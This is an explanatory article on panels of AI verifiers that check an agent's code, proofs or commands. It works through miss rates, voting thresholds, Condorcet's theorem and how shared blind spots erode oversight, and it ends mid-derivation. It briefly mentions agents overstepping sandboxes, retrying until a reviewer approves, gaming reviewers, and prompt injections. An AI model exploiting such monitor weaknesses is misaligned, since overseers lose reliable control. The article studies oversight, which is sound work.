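# Panels of independent AI verifiers: when several checkers give real assurance about an agent

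## What a panel of AI verifiers does and what counts as assurance

A panel of AI verifiers is a set of AI models or programs that each check the same piece of an AI agent's work and either approve or flag it. A fixed rule combines their verdicts into one decision. The agent may write software, prove theorems or run commands on a company's computers, so the work to be accepted or refused may be a code change, a proof or a single command. Panels are a form of AI oversight, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) defines as the use of language models to evaluate and supervise other language models.

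People turn to AI verifiers when they cannot do the checking themselves. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. To help with this, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained "critic" models to point out problems in code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. By 2025 the amount of code had become a problem too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. OpenAI's automated reviewer was by then handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside the company. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom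 named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

In mathematics the work is also too long and too specialised. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on unsolved problems and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that human attention is too limited to keep up with sorting so many papers. Formal proof checkers, programs that test every step of a proof written in a computer language, do only part of the checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026),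 a blog post about the checker Lean, describes Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. The post also describes the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the "sporadic" groups. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement is the theorem people meant.

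Handing that judgement to more AI is attractive because AI labour grows with computing power and human oversight does not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this point but warns that if the checker and the agent fail in the same ways, the amount of work that appears verified can stay the same while the true quality of the work falls.

### One decision, step by step

*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) gives an example of a panel checking a single output. The agent, an older Gemini model, produced a wrong solution to a competition mathematics problem, and five verifiers checked it separately. The verifiers ran on two small language models with different instructions, and each returned only an approval or a refusal. Two approved the solution. One had been told to answer yes or no directly, without working through the steps. The other had been told to check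 unit conversions, and it found nothing wrong because the problem had no units. The remaining three worked through the solution and caught the mistake.

The solution therefore has two approvals out of five, and whether it passes depends on the acceptance rule, which sets how many approvals an output needs. A majority rule requires three, so the panel rejects the solution, but a rule requiring two would accept it on the same verdicts. After a rejection, the people who run the system can discard the output, send it back to the agent with the reason, or pass it to a person.

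An output is bad if it fails the standard its users would apply if they could check it. A verifier's *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs it approves, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs it flags. The panel's *joint miss rate* is the share of bad outputs that every verifier approves. Measuring any of these rates requires known-bad cases, which are test outputs that someone has established are bad without relying on the panel.

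OpenAI's Auto-review illustrates the error rates of a single verifier. It is a separate agent that approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the coding agent overstepped, a miss rate of 9.7%. It allowed 99.1% of real actions that users had approved. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 0.9% if the users were right to approve, but the paper notes that users sometimes approve commands they do not fully understand.

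False alarms affect safety as well as convenience. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat higher miss rate in OpenAI's code reviewer to get fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

### What counts as assurance

Assurance, for a panel, means an upper bound on the chance that it accepts a bad output, for a stated source of outputs and with stated confidence. A complete statement would run like this: of the bad code changes that this agent writes for this repository, the panel accepts at most 2%, with 95% confidence. In symbols, with α for the bound and 1 − δ for the confidence:

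Pr[ Pr(panel accepts | output is bad) ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over future outputs from the stated source, and the outer one is over the random choice of test cases. An evaluator who repeated the whole test with fresh cases would get a true bound in at least 95% of the repetitions. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this form for false alarms, using a set of labelled examples, and notes that the same technique can control misses by swapping the roles of good and bad outputs.

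A bound means little without its stated source, which is easy to leave out. Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections (attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads) when the test covered remote code execution, theft of secrets and external uploads. When the test also covered other categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. The miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8% with no change in the verifier. Trębacz and colleagues add that most of the extra misses were actions too mild to deserve a denial, often in the researchers' own judgement as well, so part of the gap comes from what the test counted as bad.

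Agreement among verifiers is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models label the logical relation between pairs of sentences. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they agreed. Using verifiers built by different companies doesn't help much. Kohli's nine came from seven model families, but together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

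High average accuracy can also mislead. If one output in a hundred is bad, a verifier that approves everything is 99% accurate but misses every bad output.

The share of accepted outputs that are bad depends partly on how often the agent fails, so a bound on misses alone does not determine it. Suppose a panel accepts 10% of bad outputs and 90% of good ones. If 1% of the agent's outputs are bad, roughly 0.1% of what the panel accepts is bad. If half are bad, the share is 10%. Anyone who relies on accepted work therefore also needs an estimate of the agent's failure rate.

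### Independent misses

Two verifiers miss independently if, when an output is bad, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses. The chance that both miss is then the product of their miss rates. The table shows how differently the misses of two verifiers, A and B, can overlap when each misses 10% of bad outputs.

| Share of bad outputs | Independent misses | Partly shared misses | Identical misses |
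|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss (joint miss rate) | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Only A misses | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Only B misses | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Both catch | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| Chance that B misses, given that A missed | 10% | 60% | 100% |

Testing A and B separately would not distinguish the columns, because each has a 10% miss rate in all of them. If B misses exactly the same cases as A, adding B catches no additional errors.

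The definition includes the words "given that an output is bad" because two competent verifiers agree on most outputs anyway. Both approve good work and flag bad work, and their agreement does harm only when they miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way this happens, in which a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. So two verifiers that would make the same mistake as the agent will both let it pass.

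Running one model ten times does not necessarily give an operator ten independent checks, even though the runs differ because language models choose their words partly at random. If each run independently has a 10% chance of missing any given bad output, the chance that all ten runs miss it is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. But if the model always misses one particular tenth of the bad outputs and always catches the rest, its miss rate on a single run is still 10%, and the joint miss rate remains 10% after ten runs or a thousand.

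Real models fall between these extremes, and in several experiments they were uncomfortably close to the bad one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and randomly sampled 15 more answers to each. On some questions, all 15 repeated the original error. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, these repeated errors did not become rarer as model size increased, although errors that varied from run to run did. These models were answering questions, though, whereas a verifier checks an answer it has been given.

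*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judging directly by sampling one judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the correlation between the errors of repeated runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A formula that assumed independent errors mispredicted the accuracy of these juries by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for a formula that used the measured correlation. On the same benchmark, going from one run to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but this is a poor illustration of the effect of correlated errors, because independent voting would lower the accuracy of a judge that is right less than half the time.

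Repetition yields even less when randomness is set to its minimum. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) covers four judges from the Gemini and Claude families, each run ten times on the same items at that setting. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close calls, according to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026). Reruns like these are useful for checking whether a verdict is repeatable, but a judge can miss the same error every time.

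### Agents that adapt and agents that do not

An agent is non-adaptive if its outputs do not depend on the panel's verdicts or on knowledge of the panel. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a case in which a verifier sorts through existing demonstrations that were produced without access to the verifier's scores. The verifier's errors then tend to average out over the collection.

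An agent is adaptive if it chooses its outputs in response to the panel, or if someone selects or trains them in response to it. The coding agent under Auto-review is an example. When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another route. In OpenAI's internal use, it found an acceptable one more than half the time. The designers intended this, but by its second attempt the agent has learned something about the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues halt the agent after repeated denials and watch for attempts to game the reviewer.

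Adaptation can happen even if the agent isn't scheming and never sees a verdict. Lifshitz and colleagues had a model write 16 solutions and used their panels to select the one with the most approvals. This procedure selects a wrong solution that every verifier approves over a correct one that a single verifier flags. Training an agent to win the verifiers' approval has the same effect, but more strongly.

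### Four conditions and a running example

People usually justify panels by inferring from the error rates of single verifiers that the panel will rarely let a bad output through. This inference is valid only under four conditions.

1. The verifiers are informative: they approve good outputs more often than bad ones.
2. Their misses are independent.
3. The agent is non-adaptive.
4. Someone has measured the error rates on enough cases, drawn from the source of outputs to which the bound will apply.

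Verifiers can be completely uninformative. In an experiment on reports about computer networks, *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two model verifiers 6 sound dossiers and 24 with a planted defect, three times each, and both verifiers accepted all 30. No acceptance rule could use those verdicts to tell the sound dossiers from the defective ones.

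Natural errors may be too rare to test how well the checkers catch them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting known errors among cases that are otherwise verified, and scoring the checkers on false alarms as well as misses. An evaluator could also test the panel as a single unit by counting how often it accepts a known-bad case. This avoids having to assume that the checkers are independent, but it still requires a supply of known-bad cases.

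The arithmetic uses an example panel of five verifiers, each of which misses 20% of bad outputs and flags 5% of good ones. These round numbers are illustrative but not far-fetched, since the miss rate is about twice what OpenAI measured for Auto-review on overstepping actions. The example doesn't specify the panel's acceptance rule or how much the verifiers' misses overlap.

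## How independent checks add up

Suppose the five verifiers in the running example err independently, both in missing bad outputs and in raising false alarms on good ones. The panel's error rates then follow from those of the individual verifiers. Shared errors change almost every figure below, usually for the worse, so the figures show what a panel could achieve if its members' errors were independent.

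### When every verifier must approve

The first verifier lets through 20% of the bad outputs. Independence means that the second misses 20% of those as well, which leaves 4% of the original number, and the third leaves 0.8%. After all five, the joint miss rate is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%, about one bad output in 3,100. With unequal verifiers the rule is the same, and the joint miss rate is the product of the individual miss rates:

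m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Even a poor verifier helps under this rule. Three verifiers with miss rates of 10%, 20% and 50% together miss 1%.

Good outputs must pass the same five checks. Each verifier approves 95% of good outputs, so 77.4% (0.95⁵) pass all five and the panel rejects the other 22.6%. A sixth verifier would cut the joint miss rate to 0.0064% but raise the share of good outputs rejected to 26.5%.

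Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a five-check rule of this kind on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, running one verifier five times on each proof and accepting the proof only if it passed every time. With this pipeline, each of three models solved five of the six problems. An optional step reviews the verifier's complaints and deletes mistaken ones, and the solver can revise the proof to address the rest. Huang and Yang report that a rerun would very likely catch a critical error one run missed, but they did not measure the verifier's error rates. Repeated runs of one model share many of their errors, so the product rule would greatly overstate the reliability of five passes.

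*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same rule and points out that extra runs can add flags but never remove them. As the number of runs grows, misses can therefore only fall and false alarms can only rise. This holds even if the runs aren't independent, though independence determines how fast both change.

### When some of the approvals are enough

A panel can also accept an output that has at least k approvals from n verifiers. Let a be the chance that one verifier approves: the miss rate if the output is bad, and one minus the false-alarm rate if it is good. With equally good, independent verifiers, the chance that the panel accepts is

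Pr(accept) = Σ C(n, j) · aʲ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n verifiers approve. For a bad output under majority rule, the sum is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, which comes to 5.8%. These are the results for every threshold in the running example:

| Approvals required (of 5) | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected |
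|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.67% | 2.3% |
| 5 (all) | 0.032% | 22.6% |

If a five-checker panel requires four approvals instead of five, it accepts about nine in ten of the good outputs that unanimity would reject, but it also accepts 21 times as many bad outputs.

Rerunning a check until it passes amounts to applying the one-approval rule in the top row, which makes accepting a false answer more likely. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) works out a case in which a single call wrongly accepts a false answer a quarter of the time. With three independent calls, a majority accepts it with probability 5/32, or about 16%. If one pass is enough, the probability is 37/64, or about 58%, more than double that of a single call.

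### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result about majorities in 1785. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that voters choose the correct alternative independently of one another, each with the same probability above ½. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority than a smaller one, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows without limit.

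Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the original majority won by one vote. If the correct side was one vote behind, it now wins only if both new voters are right, and if it was one vote ahead, it loses only if both are wrong. If each voter has probability p of being right, the chances of these two changes are in the ratio (1 − p)p² to p(1 − p)², which simplifies to p to 1 − p. The extra pair therefore makes the majority more likely to be right exactly when p is above ½.

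The original premises don't quite fit a panel of verifiers. In the running example, a verifier is right about 95% of good outputs and 80% of bad ones. If one verifier was right, the output is a little more likely to have been good, so the others are more likely to have been right too. Their successes are therefore correlated even if they share nothing but the output. Dietrich and Spiekermann fix this by requiring independence, and competence above ½, separately for each true state, which here means separately for good and bad outputs. Under these premises, one verifier misses 20% of bad outputs, while a majority misses 10.4% with three verifiers, 5.8% with five and 0.1% with 21. But they consider the second conclusion wrong in almost all real applications, because voters also share evidence and circumstances.

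When each verifier is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and adding verifiers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each verifier misses 60% of bad outputs, a majority of five misses 68% and a majority of 21 misses 83%.

Although the majority rule fails with such verifiers, their votes can still be useful. If they approve 95% of good outputs, as before, they approve good outputs much more often than bad ones, so a threshold between the two approval rates can separate most good outputs from most bad ones. Requiring 17 approvals out of 21 would accept 3.7% of bad outputs and reject only 0.3% of good ones.

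Checking mathematical proofs seems to be such a case. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models check the same proof several times. Majority voting barely changed performance, while rejecting a proof if any check found an error gave steady gains. Their explanation is that a single check is unlikely to find an error, but a model that does find one usually has sound reasons. If five independent checks each have a 30% chance of spotting a subtle error, a majority will spot it 16% of the time, and at least one will spot it 83% of the time.

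Their best variant also divides the proof into ever smaller pieces. On 300 graded competition solutions, it raised the share of bad proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of good proofs it approved from 92% to 86%. Some of that apparent loss came from flawed proofs that had been labelled correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases where GPT-5 had rejected a proof labelled correct. In nine, the model had found a critical error that the human graders had missed. In another nine the error was minor, and in the remaining two the complaint was nonsense. For a small Qwen model, 18 of 20 complaints were nonsense. Strict rules are therefore better suited to verifiers whose objections are usually valid.

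### How many verifiers it takes

Condorcet's theorem gives no rate, but Hoeffding's inequality does. This is a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, applies it to a majority of n independent votes, each correct with probability p above ½:

Pr(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

To bring the error below a target δ, it is therefore enough to have

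n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(p − ½)²)

The quantity p − ½ is the verifier's edge over a coin toss. For a 1% error, the formula gives about 26 verifiers if each is right 80% of the time, about 230 at 60%, and about 920 at 55%. A stricter target adds comparatively few verifiers, since n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The number of votes needed depends on the inverse square of the edge, p − ½. Among n votes, the number of correct ones exceeds half the total by n(p − ½) on average, while the random variation in that number grows only with √n. The ratio of the average excess to the random variation is therefore proportional to √n(p − ½), so if the edge halves, it takes four times as many votes to restore the same ratio.

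The bound is safe but loose. For five verifiers that are right 80% of the time, it guarantees only that the majority errs at most 41% of the time, when the exact figure is 5.8%. Thirteen such verifiers, rather than 26, are already enough for a 1% error. The inverse square itself is not an artefact of the loose bound. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, proved upper and lower limits on the error of the best possible voting rule when both answers are equally likely. Both limits depend on a single quantity, Φ, which for n equal voters is

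Φ = n(p − ½) · ln(p / (1 − p))

The panel's probability of error is at most exp(−Φ/2), and it can be small only if Φ is large. When each checker's accuracy p is close to ½, Φ is about 4n(p − ½)², so the number of checkers n needed to reach a given error rate grows in proportion to 1/(p − ½)², however the votes are counted.

Requiring every verifier to approve an output takes far fewer verifiers if the only goal is to control misses. If each verifier misses 20% of bad outputs, three are enough to bring the joint miss rate below 1%, and nine bring it below one in a million. But if each has a 5% false-alarm rate, a panel of nine would reject 37% of good outputs.

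### From votes to the chance that an output is bad

Someone deciding whether to accept an output wants to know how likely it is to be bad. The joint miss rate, which is the share of bad outputs that every checker misses, is not enough to work this out. Bayes' rule gives this probability and is simplest to apply using odds. If 10% of the agent's outputs are bad, the odds that an output is good are 9 to 1 before any check. An approval multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance that the checker approves a good output divided by the chance that it approves a bad one. In the running example, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75.

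Five approvals multiply the odds that the output is good by 4.75⁵, or about 2,418. The odds become roughly 21,800 to 1, so the chance that the output is bad is about 1 in 22,000. If half of the agent's outputs were bad to begin with, the chance after five approvals would be about 1 in 2,400.

Each checker flags 5% of good outputs and 80% of bad ones, so each flag divides the odds that the output is good by 16.

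| Approvals (of 5) | Odds that the output is good | Chance that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21,800 to 1 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 286 to 1 | 0.35% |
| 3 | 3.8 to 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 1 to 20 | 95% |

Under majority rule, only 0.64% of all accepted outputs are bad, but about a fifth of those accepted by three votes to two are bad. Recording only "accepted", without the vote count, hides this difference.

Aksu turns the same calculation round to find how many unanimous approvals a target requires. With Λ for the likelihood ratio of an approval, the number is

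k ≥ ln(target odds / starting odds) / ln Λ

If the odds start at 9 to 1, it takes four approvals to reduce the chance of a bad output to 1 in 1,000 and eight to reduce it to 1 in a million. If Λ is 1, the verifier approves good and bad outputs equally often, so no number of approvals changes the odds.

An approval's value depends almost entirely on the checker's miss rate. Halving that rate would double the ratio from 4.75 to 9.5, while eliminating false alarms would raise it only to 5. Over five approvals, the doubling would make the odds 32 times better.

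### Choosing the threshold by its costs

How many approvals to require depends on how much harm comes from wrongly approving something and from wrongly rejecting it. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) modelled organisations whose members approve or reject projects but sometimes judge them wrongly. In their hierarchy, a project needs approval at each successive level. In a polyarchy, one member's approval is enough. A committee can require any number of approvals in between.

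A panel's designer can find the best threshold by considering one vote count at a time. Raising the requirement from three approvals to four changes the decision only for outputs with exactly three approvals. Those outputs are worth accepting if the odds that one is good exceed the harm of accepting a bad output divided by the harm of rejecting a good one. Li and Hai (2026) prove a version of this rule for panels of AI systems in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* and test it on the votes of 28 language models.

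The odds in the table above are therefore also the break-even points for the running example, where 10% of outputs are bad. Majority rule is best when accepting a bad output does between a twentieth and 3.8 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. From 3.8 to 286 times, requiring four approvals is best, and from 286 to about 21,800 times, the panel should require all five. Above that, the operator shouldn't accept any output on the panel's approval alone, even if it is unanimous.

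Suppose accepting a bad output does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Per 1,000 outputs, the errors under majority rule then do as much harm as rejecting 580 good outputs, compared with 207 for unanimity and 88 for the four-approval rule. If half of the outputs were bad instead of a tenth, unanimity would do the least harm at the same ratio. An operator who moves a panel to a less reliable agent may therefore need to require more approvals, even though the verifiers are no less accurate.

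Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is optimal when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and a project chosen at random would break even. If members are more likely to approve bad projects than to reject good ones, and a random project would lose money, the best threshold is a simple majority or stricter. They also find that the best threshold rises as the committee grows, but by less than one vote for each new member.

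Each check also uses resources. A hierarchy uses the same acceptance rule as a unanimous committee but stops at the first rejection. In the running example, it would average 1.25 checks on a bad output and 4.5 on a good one, while a committee always uses five. Sah and Stiglitz point out that an organisation could easily reach error-free decisions if evaluation were free. This is true in their model because each new evaluator's errors are independent of the others'.

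### Verifiers of unequal quality

Counting votes treats all verifiers alike, which wastes information when some are better than others. If their errors are independent, the best rule multiplies the starting odds by each verifier's own likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote. An approval adds

ln( (1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate )

and a flag adds

ln( false-alarm rate / (1 − miss rate) )

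which is negative for an informative verifier. As Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, explain, such a vote is optimal under independence but can be confidently wrong without it. When a verifier is right with the same probability p on good and bad outputs, both weights reduce to plus or minus ln(p / (1 − p)), a rule that Berend and Kontorovich trace to Nitzan and Paroush.

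Both error rates matter because an approval and a flag from the same verifier can shift the odds by very different amounts. For example, a set of software tests might miss 60% of bad code changes but wrongly flag only 0.1% of good ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a change is good by about 1.7, while its flag divides them by 400. If these tests replace one of the five verifiers and the vote is four to one in favour, the chance that the change is bad is about 1% when the flag comes from one of the other four, and 8% when it comes from the tests.

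A verifier that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so the rule reverses its vote. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, shows that a judge who is right 30% of the time is exactly as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, provided their accuracies are known. Li then tested whether keeping weak judges helps, using four benchmarks in which judges pick the better of two answers. After a correction fitted to labelled examples, panels of all the judges gave better probability estimates than panels of the five most accurate. On one benchmark with 174 judges, the average penalty for misplaced confidence was 0.006 with the full panel and 0.013 with the top five. Without the correction, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy.

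The weights depend on estimated error rates, and small tests can give absurd results. A verifier that was right on all 20 of its test cases has an estimated error rate of zero, so the formula would give its vote infinite weight and let it overrule all the others. Li's method adds one to both the number of right verdicts and the number of wrong ones before computing the weight. That verifier's vote then shifts the odds by a factor of 21, and a verifier with no test record has no influence.

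## What shared errors do to the calculation

Suppose all five verifiers in the running example miss the same 5% of bad outputs, perhaps code changes with a kind of security flaw that none of them checks for. Each verifier still misses 20% of bad outputs overall.

### A common blind spot

The blind spot accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points. Each verifier must therefore miss 15 of every 95 other bad outputs, or 15.8%, and the example assumes that it does so independently of the others. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this pattern a common-shock mixture. The joint miss rate is

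0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁵ ≈ 0.0501

With shared errors, all five verifiers approve about 5% of bad outputs, compared with 0.032% when misses are independent. If false alarms are still independent, the panel unanimously approves 77.4% of good outputs, as before. If 10% of the agent's outputs are bad, then out of 100,000 outputs, the panel would unanimously approve about 69,640 good ones and 501 bad ones. A unanimously approved output therefore has a 1 in 140 chance of being bad. With independent misses, the panel would unanimously approve only about three bad outputs, and the chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

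The damage depends on the acceptance rule:

| Approvals required (of 5) | Bad outputs accepted, independent misses | Bad outputs accepted, 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 22.1% |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 0.67% | 5.3% |
| 5 (all) | 0.032% | 5.0% |

Majority rule does only slightly worse, and the two most lenient rules do better, because each verifier now misses fewer of the outputs outside the blind spot. The strict rules lose most of their value. When errors were independent, requiring a fifth approval cut the number of bad outputs accepted by a factor of 21. With the blind spot, it cuts the share of bad outputs accepted only from 5.3% to 5.0%, but still raises the share of good outputs rejected from 2.3% to 22.6%.

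A four-to-one vote for approval also becomes more reassuring than a unanimous one. About 1 in 740 outputs with exactly four approvals is bad. The single flag proves that the output lies outside the blind spot, where the other four approvals are strong evidence that it is good.

Enlarging the panel does not help either. When four verifiers all approve an output, there is a 1 in 146 chance that it is bad. When ten all approve, the chance rises to 1 in 109, because each extra verifier rejects another 5% of the remaining good outputs but catches almost no more bad ones. Accepting outputs that five verifiers all approve makes sense only if accepting a bad output does less than 139 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. With independent misses, the limit was about 21,800 times.

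### The effective number of verifiers

Researchers usually summarise shared errors by their pairwise correlation. If two verifiers each have miss rate m, the correlation between their misses is

r = (share of bad outputs that both miss − m²) / (m(1 − m))

In the blind-spot example, two verifiers both miss 7.4% of bad outputs, so r is (0.074 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.21.

To see what this does to a panel, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The average score is then the share of verifiers that miss a given bad output. A single score has variance m(1 − m). The sum of n scores has n such variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r × m(1 − m). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

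Var(average) = (m(1 − m) / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the misses were independent, the bracket would equal 1. The average over k independent verifiers has variance m(1 − m)/k, and setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of verifiers:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli uses this formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey samples. With a correlation of 0.21, five verifiers are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.6. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, about 4.8 here, however large the panel is. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies this limit to language-model judges with average correlations of 0.49 and 0.71, giving at most about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges.

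*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula compares the variances of raw errors only when all the judges' errors have the same variance. Verifiers with very different miss rates don't meet this condition.

A bigger problem is that calculating the correlation over good and bad outputs together makes independent verifiers look correlated. In the running example, where 10% of outputs are bad, the verdicts of five fully independent verifiers have a correlation of 0.46 only because competent verifiers mostly agree. The formula would then count the five as 1.8 independent verifiers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore computes the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses. In its pooled data, two reasoning models appeared to have much more correlated verdicts than the others, but the difference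 disappeared when correct and incorrect responses were separated.

The effective number also doesn't directly measure the joint miss rate. The blind-spot panel has 2.7 effective verifiers and a true joint miss rate of 5%, almost four times the 1.3% you get by computing 0.2 to the power 2.7.

### The error floor

Condorcet's theorem promises near-certainty from a large enough majority, but correlated errors can stop the improvement well short of that. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the limit from a model with one shared factor. Every verifier has a hidden score for each output,

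Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

where U is the same for all verifiers and ξ is separate noise for each one. Both follow the standard normal distribution. U can stand for how easy the error is to spot. A verifier misses the error when Z falls below a threshold τ, chosen so that this happens with probability m. In symbols, τ = Φ⁻¹(m), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

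The parameter ρ is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between two verifiers' hidden scores. It is larger than the correlation between their misses. With a 20% miss rate, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between misses.

Now hold U fixed at some value u. Only the separate noise still varies, so the misses are independent, each with probability

Φ( (τ − √ρ × u) / √(1 − ρ) )

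In a very large panel, the share of verifiers that miss settles at this probability. The majority is wrong when the share exceeds one half, which happens when u is below τ/√ρ. Since U is standard normal, the chance of this is

Error floor = Φ( Φ⁻¹(m) / √ρ )

For m = 20% and ρ = 0.6, the expression inside the outer Φ is −0.842 / 0.775 = −1.087, and the floor is 13.9%. Adding unlimited verifiers therefore removes less than a third of a single verifier's misses. The floor is 3.0% at a latent correlation of 0.2 and 18.8% at 0.9.

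Turkmen and colleagues prove that the floor applies even to the best possible rule for combining votes when both answers are equally likely and the models err in the same way on each. If only misses matter, a panel can still get its miss rate below the floor by requiring every verifier to approve. In this model, the joint miss rate falls towards zero as the panel grows, because each new verifier has some chance of catching any given bad output. But the share of good outputs accepted also falls towards zero.

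### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The Gaussian model and the blind-spot model disagree about what happens to the joint miss rate in a large panel, and no amount of data on pairs of verifiers can settle which is right. Three verifiers are enough to show this. Suppose each misses 20% of bad outputs and every pair jointly misses 7%, a correlation of 0.19. Let t be the share that all three miss. The shares for the other possible outcomes follow by subtraction:

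- A particular pair misses and the third verifier catches: 7% − t
- One particular verifier misses and the other two catch: 6% + t
- All three catch: 61% − t

None of these can be negative, so t can be anything from 0% to 7%. Here are the two extremes:

| Share of bad outputs | Misses never overlap in all three | Every overlap includes all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three miss | 0% | 7% |
| Exactly two miss | 21% | 0% |
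| Exactly one misses | 18% | 39% |
| None misses | 61% | 54% |

The panels in the two columns have the same individual miss rates, pairwise correlations and effective number of verifiers (about 2.2). If all three verifiers must approve, the first panel accepts no bad outputs and the second accepts 7% of them. Under majority rule, the first panel accepts 21% of bad outputs, slightly more than a single verifier would, while the second still accepts 7%.

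Chen proves the general result that, for three or more models, individual and pairwise error rates don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. Pairwise data do set a ceiling, because a full panel can't miss together more often than any two of its members do. In the blind-spot example this ceiling is 7.4%, not far above the true 5%, but for many panels it will be much too pessimistic. Using a Gaussian model to estimate the rate can be too optimistic. When Chen fitted one to every pair among 67 language models, it predicted less than half of the mathematics problems that all 67 got wrong, though there were only 17 such problems.

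### The worst case for a majority

For majority votes, pairwise data give a useful guarantee. Let W be the share of verifiers that miss a bad output, with average m and variance v. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's, limits how often W can reach one half:

Pr(W ≥ ½) ≤ v / (v + (½ − m)²)

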